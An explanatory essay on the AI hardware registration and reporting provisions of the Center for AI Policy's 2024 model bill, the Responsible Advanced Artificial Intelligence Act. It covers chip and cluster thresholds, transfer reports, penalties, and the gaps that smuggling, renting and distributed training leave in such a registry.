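# Registration and Reporting of AI Hardware under the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024

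## The 2024 model bill and its reasons for tracking hardware

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) is a draft federal law that the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, published in the spring of 2024. The draft, which Congress never enacted, would have set up a federal agency to license the most capable AI systems and track the specialised computer chips that companies use to build them.

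### Origins of the bill

Model legislation is bill text that people outside a legislature write, hoping a legislator will introduce all or part of it. It has no legal force of its own. On the web page for its model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), CAIP invited Congressional offices to use "part or all" of the text and promised to help adapt portions to each office's needs. An office that disliked the licensing scheme could therefore have used only the hardware provisions.

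CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It wanted Congress to pass binding rules against catastrophic risks from AI, such as AI-assisted bioweapons and systems that escape human control. It released its draft bill in two steps, first on 11 March 2024 alongside an Action Plan by the company Gladstone AI, which had sought views from more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI laboratories. CAIP said the bill corresponded to the plan's fourth "line of effort", but it did not endorse every suggestion in the 284-page plan.

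The public launch followed on 9 April. CAIP's *Release* (2024) lists the bill's provisions as a new agency, permits, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protection and emergency powers. In it, the group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the danger. A forum post from the same week, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quotes a Politico Pro report that the draft had no congressional sponsors.

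### Chips, clusters and FLOP

The bill sorts AI systems partly by how much computation went into them, so knowing a few computing terms makes its provisions easier to follow.

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which manufacturers first designed to draw images on a screen. Nvidia's H100 was a leading GPU when CAIP wrote its bill. Jakub Kraus recalls in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, an issue of CAIP's newsletter, that researchers trained one of the world's best AI models on two chips in 2012. By 2025, training a top model took tens of thousands. Engineers link the chips into a cluster with fast connections so that they can all work on one task.

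Training is the most demanding of those tasks. A developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Once training ends, the weights can be saved as a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that hardware performs per second. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that rate, a single H100 needs about 79 years to complete 10^24 FLOP, the amount at which the bill begins to regulate a model. A cluster of 1,000 needs about a month. If lawmakers set a threshold in FLOP, it applies to the making of a particular model, whereas a threshold in FLOP/s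 applies to a machine, however its owner uses it.

### The agency and its levels of concern

The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration (FAISA). According to *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading of the draft, the President would appoint FAISA's Administrator and the Senate would confirm the choice. Senior officials could not hold AI-related stock or have worked at a leading AI laboratory in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. FAISA could also hire faster than other agencies and pay 150 percent of base salary in many posts. These staffing rules matter for the hardware provisions because CAIP expected that a useful picture of the country's chips would require competent analysts as well as good data.

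The bill divides AI systems into four levels of concern.

| Level of concern | Initial definition | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | No restrictions |
| Medium | At least 10^24 FLOP, without meeting the test for a higher level | Developer registers the training plan in advance and tests the system every month |
| High | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Developer needs permits |
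| Extremely high | FAISA to write a definition within 12 months of passage | FAISA to set deployment requirements within 30 months |

The bill classifies AI systems only partly by computation. A medium-concern system that scored 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks would become a high-concern one, and its developer would have to report the result and stop training. The developer would then need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model weights, and deployment to users. A panel of three officials, whom the bill calls AI Judges, would decide each application, normally within 60 days. The hardware permit would give advance permission to use a particular collection of machines for high-concern work. It is separate from section 12 of the bill, which covers the tracking of high-performance AI hardware.

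Tracking hardware would also help officials use the bill's emergency powers, since they can hardly cut off access to a cluster they do not know exists. Mowshowitz reports that the President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer with Congress's consent, and that the available measures include seizing model weights, restricting access to hardware and ordering a general moratorium. Green-Lowe, in a *letter to the editor of Reason magazine*, defended these provisions against the critic Neil Chilson and pointed out that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

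### The case for governing AI through hardware

CAIP worried about what AI models can do, and tracking hardware is an indirect way to address that concern. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), published in February 2024, two months before the bill's public launch, gives the standard defence of this approach. It argues that computing power, or "compute", is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, research institutes and universities, and they disagreed about which policies, if any, should follow.

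The bill's case for tracking hardware begins with the link between computation and capability. The computation behind notable models had doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. Chip performance for a given price doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more money and wiring more chips together. Hardware records could therefore be informative, because a company can keep a better algorithm to itself but has to get ten thousand extra chips from a seller and install them in a building.

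Large clusters are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. But some owners might put a site underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images do not show which data centers hold AI chips. A duty to report would fill some of these gaps, at least for owners who comply.

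Chips can also be counted, and their makers publish their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. To use a chip, a person must possess it or rent time on it from someone who does, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Data, algorithms and trained models are different because a copy costs almost nothing and the original owner cannot take it back. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

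The concentrated supply chain strengthens the case for tracking hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of those chips, and Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs. New firms cannot enter quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A regulator can therefore start tracking chips at a handful of firms, although the chips soon spread to many more.

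Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating harmful uses of AI, as governments do with most products, is not enough because deployment is harder to monitor than development. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but a single copy of the finished model may run on a few dozen, and thieves or careless owners can spread the weights to people unknown to regulators. Some dangers could also arise inside the developer's own offices before any release. Sastry and colleagues therefore want rules on development as well as use, and consider compute the most practical thing to monitor. This is a good argument for regulating development, but it does not settle how much a regulator could learn from ownership records alone. The paper treats a chip registry as one of several possible aids to what it calls visibility.

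CAIP's own reasoning was more practical and more concerned with emergencies. It told prospective donors in 2025 that the government had no list of the country's data centers and no quick way to learn who was building new ones. If officials ever decided to halt some kinds of AI development, they would first have to hire experts, agree on standards and collect the data, which CAIP thought would take at least several months. CAIP wanted the government to be able to carry out a pause, though it was not calling for one, and it saw the hardware records and the people who would read them as part of that ability.

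The step from computing power to danger is the weakest part of the general case. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calls training compute a high-level proxy and warns that better algorithms will force regulators to revise their thresholds. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) goes much further, with a model in which each increase in computation brings a smaller gain than the last, so developers with modest resources end up close to the leaders. Restricting total compute might then fail to keep frontier capabilities from becoming common. The paper presents this as an implication of a model in a fast-changing field. The largest firms were still betting against this conclusion in 2025, when, according to Kraus, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned more than $300 billion of capital spending with a focus on AI.

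Even if the projection is right, it is a stronger argument against withholding chips than against recording who has them. But regulators would have to look at smaller and smaller holdings, and therefore at many more owners. RAAIA's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is already a hundredth of the 10^26 that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* gives as the focus of US policy, and a tenth of the European figure. Mowshowitz, who favoured the bill's general approach, thought RAAIA's threshold was too low. The Administrator would review the high-concern thresholds every year, but only to correct those that had become inadequate. Mowshowitz wanted the review to remove unnecessary ones as well.

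Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, welcomed the bill but objected that developers might learn to train a frontier model across scattered machines, without gathering a large stock of specialised chips. Mowshowitz expected this method to remain inefficient and hard to scale for some time, and thought monitoring should go ahead meanwhile. He thereby conceded that the case for monitoring clusters depends on the technical limits of distributed training, which could change.

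Later writers have mostly accepted the basic argument but questioned the policies governments base on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but criticizes policy instruments for assuming technical feasibility without demonstrating it. This criticism applies most to schemes that need new functions inside the chip. Owners can file reports with existing technology, but it is difficult to ensure that the reports are true.

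*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the properties that make chips easy to meter and deny also make them useful to states and corporations that want to keep computing power to themselves. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues had listed concentration of power among the risks, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets, and had advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone. A list of owners would not by itself take computing power from anyone, but under RAAIA the agency that received the hardware information would also decide on permits, so the objection cannot be dismissed.

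### What became of the bill

Early commentators said little about chips. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", and Chilson, then head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the breadth of the agency's rulemaking authority. Mowshowitz found the bill serious and thoughtful, though flawed. None of the hostile critics he quoted singled out the hardware monitoring, and in his own comment on it he asked for the bill to specify which hardware counted.

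In April 2025 CAIP replaced the draft with the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA), which kept hardware monitoring but, according to CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2025), based its permits on independent private audits. Green-Lowe appealed publicly for donations that year, saying that CAIP had failed to win support from its traditional funders and would have to shut within 30 days without new money. The money did not arrive in time, and in the newsletter's farewell issue Kraus announced that CAIP was "shuttering operations due to a lack of funding", while expressing some hope that new donors might revive it. None did, and CAIP, which had written and promoted both versions of the bill, closed.

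## What owners and sellers of AI hardware would have to do

A company could have duties under section 12, on monitoring, without needing a hardware permit under section 8, because those permits apply only to high-concern AI.

Public discussion of the bill covers permits in much more detail than monitoring. Neither the Center for AI Policy's launch release nor Mowshowitz's commentary specifies how fast a chip would have to be to count, how small a holding an owner would have to register, which events would trigger a report, what the report would have to contain, when it would be due, who could see it, or what the penalty would be for failing to file. The bill's other provisions and comparable proposals narrow down some of these points.

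### Which chips and clusters would count

Mowshowitz objected that "high performance" needed a definition. A company that buys chips can tell whether it has to register only if the law gives a number it can compare with a manufacturer's data sheet. The bill's threshold of 10^24 FLOP does not provide one because it applies to training runs, not machines.

The objection may have been partly unfair. Mowshowitz wrote that he had skipped sections he took for boilerplate, so the bill's definitions could have contained a number that he did not mention. When a critic complained in 2025 that CAIP's model legislation would go out of date, Green-Lowe quoted a clause that let the Administrator change the technical thresholds for several defined terms, including "high-performance AI chip" and "major AI hardware cluster". This gives the possibility some support, because a text with that clause would have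 defined both terms with thresholds.

That text was probably RAIA, the 2025 revision, because the critic attacked a definition of frontier AI that used 10^26 FLOP in some cases, while the 2024 draft regulated models starting at 10^24 FLOP. The clause is therefore good evidence that CAIP had defined its hardware terms by 2025, but weaker evidence that it had done so when Mowshowitz raised his objection.

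Another bill, the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal on chip exports, has a usable definition. It covers any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. This figure is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. At 16-bit precision, an H100 scores about 16,000. Chips that score as low as 1,600 are also covered if they have enough performance per square millimetre of silicon, and a chip with very fast memory or connections can be covered whatever its score.

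If RAAIA had adopted the figure of 4,800 and nothing else, the rule would have covered some gaming computers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,300, so its owners would have had to register with a federal agency. A workable rule would also need a minimum number of chips or an exemption for consumer products.

Lawmakers can define covered hardware by the cluster instead of the chip. ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a database copy of a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defines a computing cluster as machines connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At 16-bit precision, that means about 100,000 H100s. H100s work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would be enough if the regulator counted 8-bit operations.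 A careful definition therefore has to specify the precision. A firm with 5,000 H100s would have thousands of covered chips under the GAIN AI Act but would fall far below the California bill's threshold for a cluster.

### Changing the definitions

FAISA could have changed whatever number RAAIA started with. Mowshowitz had Google's Gemini model summarize sections 5 and 6, and the summary he reproduces lists a power to update technical definitions. An AI-written summary is weak evidence by itself, but he also directly quotes part of section 6 that sets out how courts should review rules that make a definition stricter. That part would be pointless if the Administrator could not write such rules.

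If the agency adopted a stricter definition "related to frontier AI", a court could weaken it or set it aside only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risks, or that the Administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. The quoted provision sets no such test for rules that loosen a definition. A chip owner who challenged a lower registration threshold would probably have faced this test, but could have argued that a definition of hardware is not "related to frontier AI".

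Congress would also have had less control than usual over the Administrator's rules. Major federal rules normally take effect after at least 60 days, which gives Congress time to consider a resolution of disapproval. The Administrator could have waived this delay by finding that it would leave a major security risk in place, though Congress could still have disapproved the rule afterwards.

After Congress disapproves a rule, the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form. RAAIA would have treated a rule as different if it changed at least one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. If Congress had rejected a rule covering chips from 10^15 FLOP/s upward, FAISA could have issued a new one starting at 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which would have covered more chips. Mowshowitz thought this provision should be removed. By contrast, the Senate Banking Committee text lets officials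 add technical parameters to the GAIN AI Act's definition only from 36 months after enactment.

Frequent changes to the threshold burden owners, since a firm that had no duties when it bought its chips could take on duties later without buying anything more. But a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary hardware as chips improved, so CAIP preferred to let the agency update it.

### Registering hardware and reporting transfers

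In a typical chip registry, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it, chip owners or data center operators tell a central regulator which chips they have and where the chips are. When somebody sells chips, the parties update the registry with the new owner and location.

The choice between registering owners and registering operators matters because many companies keep their servers in someone else's building and pay for space and power. The server owner has the purchase records, while the building operator controls the doors and the electricity. FAISA would want the owner's name to follow sales and the operator's name to act quickly. A register of owners would not include customers who rent computing time over the internet, since they neither own the servers nor operate the building.

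The same paper describes a registry of data centers, including buildings that hold no AI chips but could hold them later. One possible cut-off is a power draw of more than 1 megawatt, roughly what 1,000 H100s need. A registry of buildings has far fewer entries than a registry of chips, and buildings do not move. However, it does not show when a chip passes from one owner to another.

Purchases and sales are the obvious events to report, but others are harder to classify. A firm may lease its chips to another for three years, which changes who controls them but not who owns them. One company may buy another, leaving the chips in the same racks under a new parent company. An owner may also move a cluster to a different state. A rule that covered only hardware sales would leave the register out of date in all three cases, and an official who needed to find the hardware in an emergency would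 care most about the move.

To be useful for the bill's other purposes, a registration would have to include at least the owner's identity, the model and number of chips, and the address where they are kept. A transfer report would add the other party and the date. FAISA would receive training plans in advance, but it would normally receive transfer reports after the transfer had happened. The longer the delay, the more often the register would list the wrong owner.

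Owners would also want to know who could read their filings, since a list of a firm's chips and their locations would be valuable to competitors and thieves. Section 13 provides for a yearly statistical report to Congress, which FAISA could compile without naming individual firms. Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, complained that confidentiality could stop the agency's Deputy Administrator for Public Interest from acting, so the draft evidently placed some limits on how information could be used. Existing law would also have given owners some protection, because federal agencies may withhold confidential business information when answering freedom of information requests.

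### Penalties

The penalties Mowshowitz describes relate to permits and emergency orders. Section 15 makes it a felony, with a prison term of 10 to 25 years, to defy an emergency order, train a system after FAISA has refused a permit, knowingly break a permit's conditions, or knowingly make false statements in an application. Lesser offences, which carry six months to a year, include using or improving a frontier model without a permit and submitting an application that the applicant knows is incomplete or misleading.

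His list does not include failure to register chips. He adds that the section has further enforcement rules, which seemed standard to him, so the omission does not show that owners could have ignored section 12 without penalty. Federal law already punishes people who knowingly make materially false statements to a government agency, so a false registration would have been risky in any case. Prosecuting an owner who filed nothing is harder, and a registry needs its own penalty for failing to file if it is to cover owners who would rather not register.

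Mowshowitz criticised a similar gap in the permit rules because he disliked the incentive it created. Someone who went ahead after being refused a permit would commit a felony, while someone who never applied would commit only a misdemeanor. The registry would have the same problem if the penalty for lying on a form were heavier than the penalty for never sending one.

### The hardware permit

A weather service with thousands of fast chips might have had to register them. But it would not have needed an ordinary hardware permit to run forecasts, because the bill lists weather forecasting among the specialised uses that qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages.

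According to Mowshowitz, a permit holder who wants to "substantially change, add to or supplement" the approved collection of hardware must apply again. He found this reasonable if the process is quick and cheap in easy cases. The bill does not specify the application fee, but it has exemptions for research, fast-track and open source applicants.

FAISA would score hardware applications on three plans, which cover cybersecurity, physical theft, and customer controls such as know-your-customer checks. All three concern outsiders who might gain access to the machines, which makes sense for a cloud provider that never sees the models its customers train. FAISA would also consider general factors, including the applicant's resources and reputation. It could attach conditions, such as outside audits or limits on the use of computing power, and could require insurance.

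Mowshowitz approved of the hardware criteria, provided the agency turned them into objective thresholds. He was less comfortable with scoring permit applicants on their reputation, because officials could use it to keep out newcomers or people they disliked. A refused applicant could appeal to a board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Hardware monitoring raises less of this worry, since officials do not approve or refuse registrations. But the same agency would run the monitoring and permit systems, and an owner might reasonably expect a late transfer report to count against its reputation in its next permit application.

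### Use of the records elsewhere in the bill

The simplest use for a hardware register is to check the training plans that Section 7 requires. Before training a medium-concern system, a developer must state who will do the training, the maximum computation, the system's purpose and the location, including any cloud service. An analyst at FAISA could look up the location in the register and see whether the machines there could do the job. For example, a site with 5,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would take about 58 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. If the developer said it would finish in a week, it would need more hardware elsewhere, and the analyst could ask for that hardware's location.

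Emergency powers depend more heavily on the register, because an official has to address a section 16 order to someone. With a current register, FAISA could send the order to the owner of each large cluster on the same day. An accurate register also makes the threat of prison more effective, because the felony applies to people who fail to take steps within their power to comply. A firm that had sold its chips a month earlier could truthfully say it had no control over them, and FAISA would then have to find the buyer.

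### An example: buying, adding and selling chips

Suppose FAISA has defined H100s as high-performance chips and runs its registry on the usual design. A cloud company buys 5,000 H100s, later adds 1,000 to the same cluster, and then sells 500 to a university.

| Step | Chips held afterwards | Registry | Hardware permit, if the cluster serves high-concern AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 5,000 | 5,000 | Company registers the chips and their location | Company needs a permit before that use begins |
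| Adds 1,000 | 6,000 | Company adds the new chips to its entry | Probably a new application |
| Sells 500 | 5,500 | Entry changes, with the university as new owner of 500 | Unclear for the company; the university needs its own permit for such use |

The first purchase is the easiest step. At 40 percent of top speed, 5,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in just under six days, so any sensible threshold for a large cluster would probably include them. The seller might also have to file a report, which would give FAISA two reports of the same sale.

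The 1,000 extra chips increase the cluster by 20 percent. They clearly "add to" the hardware, but the word "substantially" makes the permit rule ambiguous. If "substantially" applies only to changes, the company must apply again even for one additional chip. If it also applies to additions, someone has to decide whether 20 percent is substantial. Most companies would ask the agency before switching on the new machines, and a normal review could take up to 60 days. The chips would lose value in the meantime, so the company would have reason to request a permit for all 6,000 from the start.

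The sale removes about 8 percent of the cluster. A smaller cluster seems to create no new danger, but it differs from the one FAISA approved. The permit covers the company's cluster and not each chip in it, so it does not pass to the university with the 500 chips. Whether the university has to register them depends on the minimum holding. It would appear in the register as a new owner if the minimum were 100 chips, but if the minimum were 1,000, the chips would drop out of the register unless sellers always had to name their buyers. With the higher minimum and no such requirement, the company could break up its whole cluster into lots of 500, and FAISA would have no record of who currently owned any of the chips.

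### What changed in the 2025 bill

CAIP's revised bill, RAIA, targeted far fewer developers. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it exempts those who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow AI with limited applications. If H100s rent for $2 an hour, a developer could reach RAAIA's lowest threshold, 10^24 FLOP, for about $1.4 million. Spending $1 billion entirely on renting chips would buy roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP, some 700 times as much.

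This exemption is a poor guide to who would have had hardware duties. A cloud company may own 100,000 chips and train no models, so its training budget does not indicate the size of its clusters. A hardware rule needs a measure of hardware, and the clause Green-Lowe quoted suggests that CAIP had one in its definitions of a high-performance chip and a major cluster.

RAIA also put more weight on security. The Center for AI Policy describes minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and know-your-customer checks at AI data centers. RAAIA would have scored applications for a hardware permit on the same subjects, so a strong plan against theft might have made up for weak checks on customers. Minimum standards require every data center to do enough on all three.

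Under the broader monitoring promised in the new bill's press release, a team of government experts would track AI trends and developments and share what they learned with federal agencies. The release does not mention a register of chips or reports of sales. RAIA's emergency powers came with compensation for innocent parties, which would have mattered to a data center owner whose machines the government shut down because of a customer's actions.

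## What the records would show and what they would miss

FAISA would learn from a chip register how much computation each owner could perform, but not how much of that capacity the owner used or for what.

### From chip counts to training runs

An analyst can calculate training time from a chip count by assuming, as in the earlier examples, that chips of 10^15 FLOP/s run at 40 percent of that speed. A cluster of 1,000 chips reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, and one of 100,000 reaches 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

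| Chips in the cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 1.4 days | 14 days |

The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip is realistic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, at 200,000 chips and 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 10^15 per chip. The 40 percent is an assumption, and if a cluster reaches only 20 percent, every time in the table doubles. The estimate is rough, but good enough to separate a site that could train a leading model this year from one that could not.

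It is also an upper limit, because owners use their chips for other things. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports that OpenAI used about half its 2025 capacity for research and training and the rest to serve users. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 research capacity went to experiments rather than final training runs. An analyst who assumed that a company's whole fleet was training one model would greatly overestimate the computing power used to train it.

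### What public sources already reveal

Pilz and colleagues had no power to demand answers, so they used company announcements, news and voluntary rankings to compile a list of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They estimate that the list covered only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. It included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, but coverage was poor for Google, which uses its own chips internally and seldom publicizes where it installs them. This is a good argument for compulsory reports, since determined researchers using public sources missed most of the capacity.

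Public estimates have since improved by starting from chip sales. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Officials would therefore learn little new from a register about these five companies' total holdings, but more about individual sites and about other owners, for whom Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown.

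### Chips that nobody reports

People who break the law with their chips will not register them truthfully. The best evidence on how many chips go missing comes from smuggling to China, since US rules forbid exporting the most advanced chips there.

The most familiar estimate of AI chip smuggling is 140,000 chips in 2024. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The figure is the median of a model whose results ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. The study describes two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies, buy large lots directly from server makers and send part of them on. To get a range of totals, the model repeatedly draws random values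 for unknown quantities, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. The study bases these inputs on press reports where possible, and warns that the result is an extrapolation from known cases.

CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for almost 300,000 of these. The rest depends heavily on a guess that outsiders detect about a quarter of all diversion, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total is therefore very uncertain, but even the low end of the interval is more computing power than all of Colossus has.

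A prosecution that began in March 2026 shows how smugglers might evade a register. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The company signed false papers naming itself as the final user, and a shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for China. When inspectors were due, the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. They loosened serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the replicas.

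One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. According to the indictment, he also lied to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

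If the allegations are right, a transfer report would have contained the same lie. The seller would have named the Southeast Asian company as the new owner, and an inspector with a list of serial numbers might have found every one of them on a dummy.

But officials can still detect smuggling from false records by comparing them with other evidence. Prosecutors say the company could not have stored or used so many servers, and an analyst who compared its purchases with the size and power supply of its buildings might have noticed. Epoch AI cites a similar discrepancy at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Press reports put its imports at 136,000 or more Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference gives investigators a reason to examine the company, but it does not prove that the remaining processors went to China, and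 Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

Reports from several parties make such comparisons easier. CNAS proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes certifying distributors and having approved shipping firms report to BIS as well. A smuggler would then need the shipper's help or have to deceive the shipper too.

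RAAIA's reports would have been most useful for chips first owned by American companies. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. Some such companies later leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A transfer report should record the sales, but it would miss the leases unless the rule covered changes of control. The register would not show that a company had Chinese owners unless the form required companies to name their owners.

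### Owners and users

Even if every owner reported accurately, the register would leave out some of the most important AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but says both own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a register of owners would list those companies instead. Epoch AI warns that its own public figures in *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) have the same limitation, because they track ownership rather than use.

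For example, Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data center, more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). The data center belongs to xAI, which is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. One of the largest clusters in the world passed to a competing developer, but a register of owners would have shown no change, because the owner, the chips and the address stayed the same.

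The bill's training plans would partly show who is using a cluster, because they would name any cloud service involved. If no plan was linked to a huge cluster, an official could call the owner and ask who was using it. This works well when one customer uses a whole site, but not when a cloud company has hundreds of customers. A customer renting 1,000 chips would use less than half a percent of Colossus 1 and could still reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. To find that customer, FAISA would need the cloud company's records of how much each customer rents.

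The gap matters less in an emergency, because the owner can cut off the machines whoever is renting them.

### Thresholds that age

A fixed threshold would cover different machines every year. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 2.5 times a year. Chip count and performance per chip each grew 1.6 times a year, so each accounted for about half of the growth.

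If performance per chip continued to rise at that rate, about 95 new chips would do the work of 1,000 after five years. A register that counted chips and ignored their speed would then miss a cluster able to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. A threshold in FLOP/s has the opposite problem, because it would cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips got faster. California's vetoed bill set its cluster threshold at 10^20 FLOP/s, and in March 2025 Colossus, then the leading system, was only twice as fast. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system in 2030 will reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s with two million chips. At that speed per chip, 10,000 chips would reach California's threshold, compared with about 100,000 in 2025.

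One alternative is to define a large cluster by comparison with the largest. Pilz and colleagues included a system in their data only if it had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when it began operating. That threshold was about 2,000 H100s in March 2025 and, on their projection, would be a hundred times higher in 2030. The list would stay short, but it would omit new clusters that could train a 10^24 FLOP model in two weeks. A relative threshold therefore suits a government that worries only about the frontier better than it suits RAAIA. The bill regulated models at or above a fixed amount of computation, and those models would not become safer as others trained larger ones.

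RAAIA relied instead on the Administrator's power to update definitions. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) took the same approach to a federal reporting rule, supporting computing power as an "interim and evolving threshold". Revising the numbers is probably the best available response, but it depends on the agency keeping up. At the growth rates above, a threshold left unrevised for three years would be off by a factor of about four for single chips and about 16 for leading clusters.

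### Training on scattered machines

Jules Robins objected that developers might train on scattered machines, and compared the method to SETI, whose SETI@home project used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life. Robins was thinking of a recent Google paper and acknowledged that CAIP had drafted most of its bill before the idea became widely known. Mowshowitz had seen the same paper and was counting on the method's inefficiency, but added that if regulators did lose the ability to monitor computing power, all the other options would get worse.

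The inefficiency of scattered training makes it harder to evade a register only up to a point, since a developer can compensate with more chips. If scattered machines achieve 10 percent of their top speed instead of 40, reaching 10^24 FLOP in 29 days takes 4,000 H100s, which would fit in eight sites of 500. If owners had to register only sites with 1,000 chips or more, FAISA would see none of them. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 400,000 chips and 800 such sites, which would be much harder to buy and run unnoticed. Scattered training could therefore hide a run at RAAIA's low threshold much more easily than one at the frontier.

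FAISA could close part of this gap by counting all the chips an owner holds, wherever they are. Eight sites with one owner would then appear as 4,000 chips, but the records would still miss eight sites with separate owners, as well as thousands of volunteers.

Power supply gives the largest developers a different reason to spread out. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial facility uses. They think companies may therefore divide training runs among several sites. Each site would still be enormous, so the register would include all of them. But an analyst who treated each cluster separately would underestimate what the company could train, so FAISA would need to know which sites were connected. This supports only half of Robins's objection, because the developer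 would not need a single site but would still need a very large stock of specialised chips.

### Burden and confidentiality

Nobody had to file anything under RAAIA, but companies responded to a similar proposal. In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from firms with very large AI models or computing clusters. It estimated that up to 15 firms would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each.

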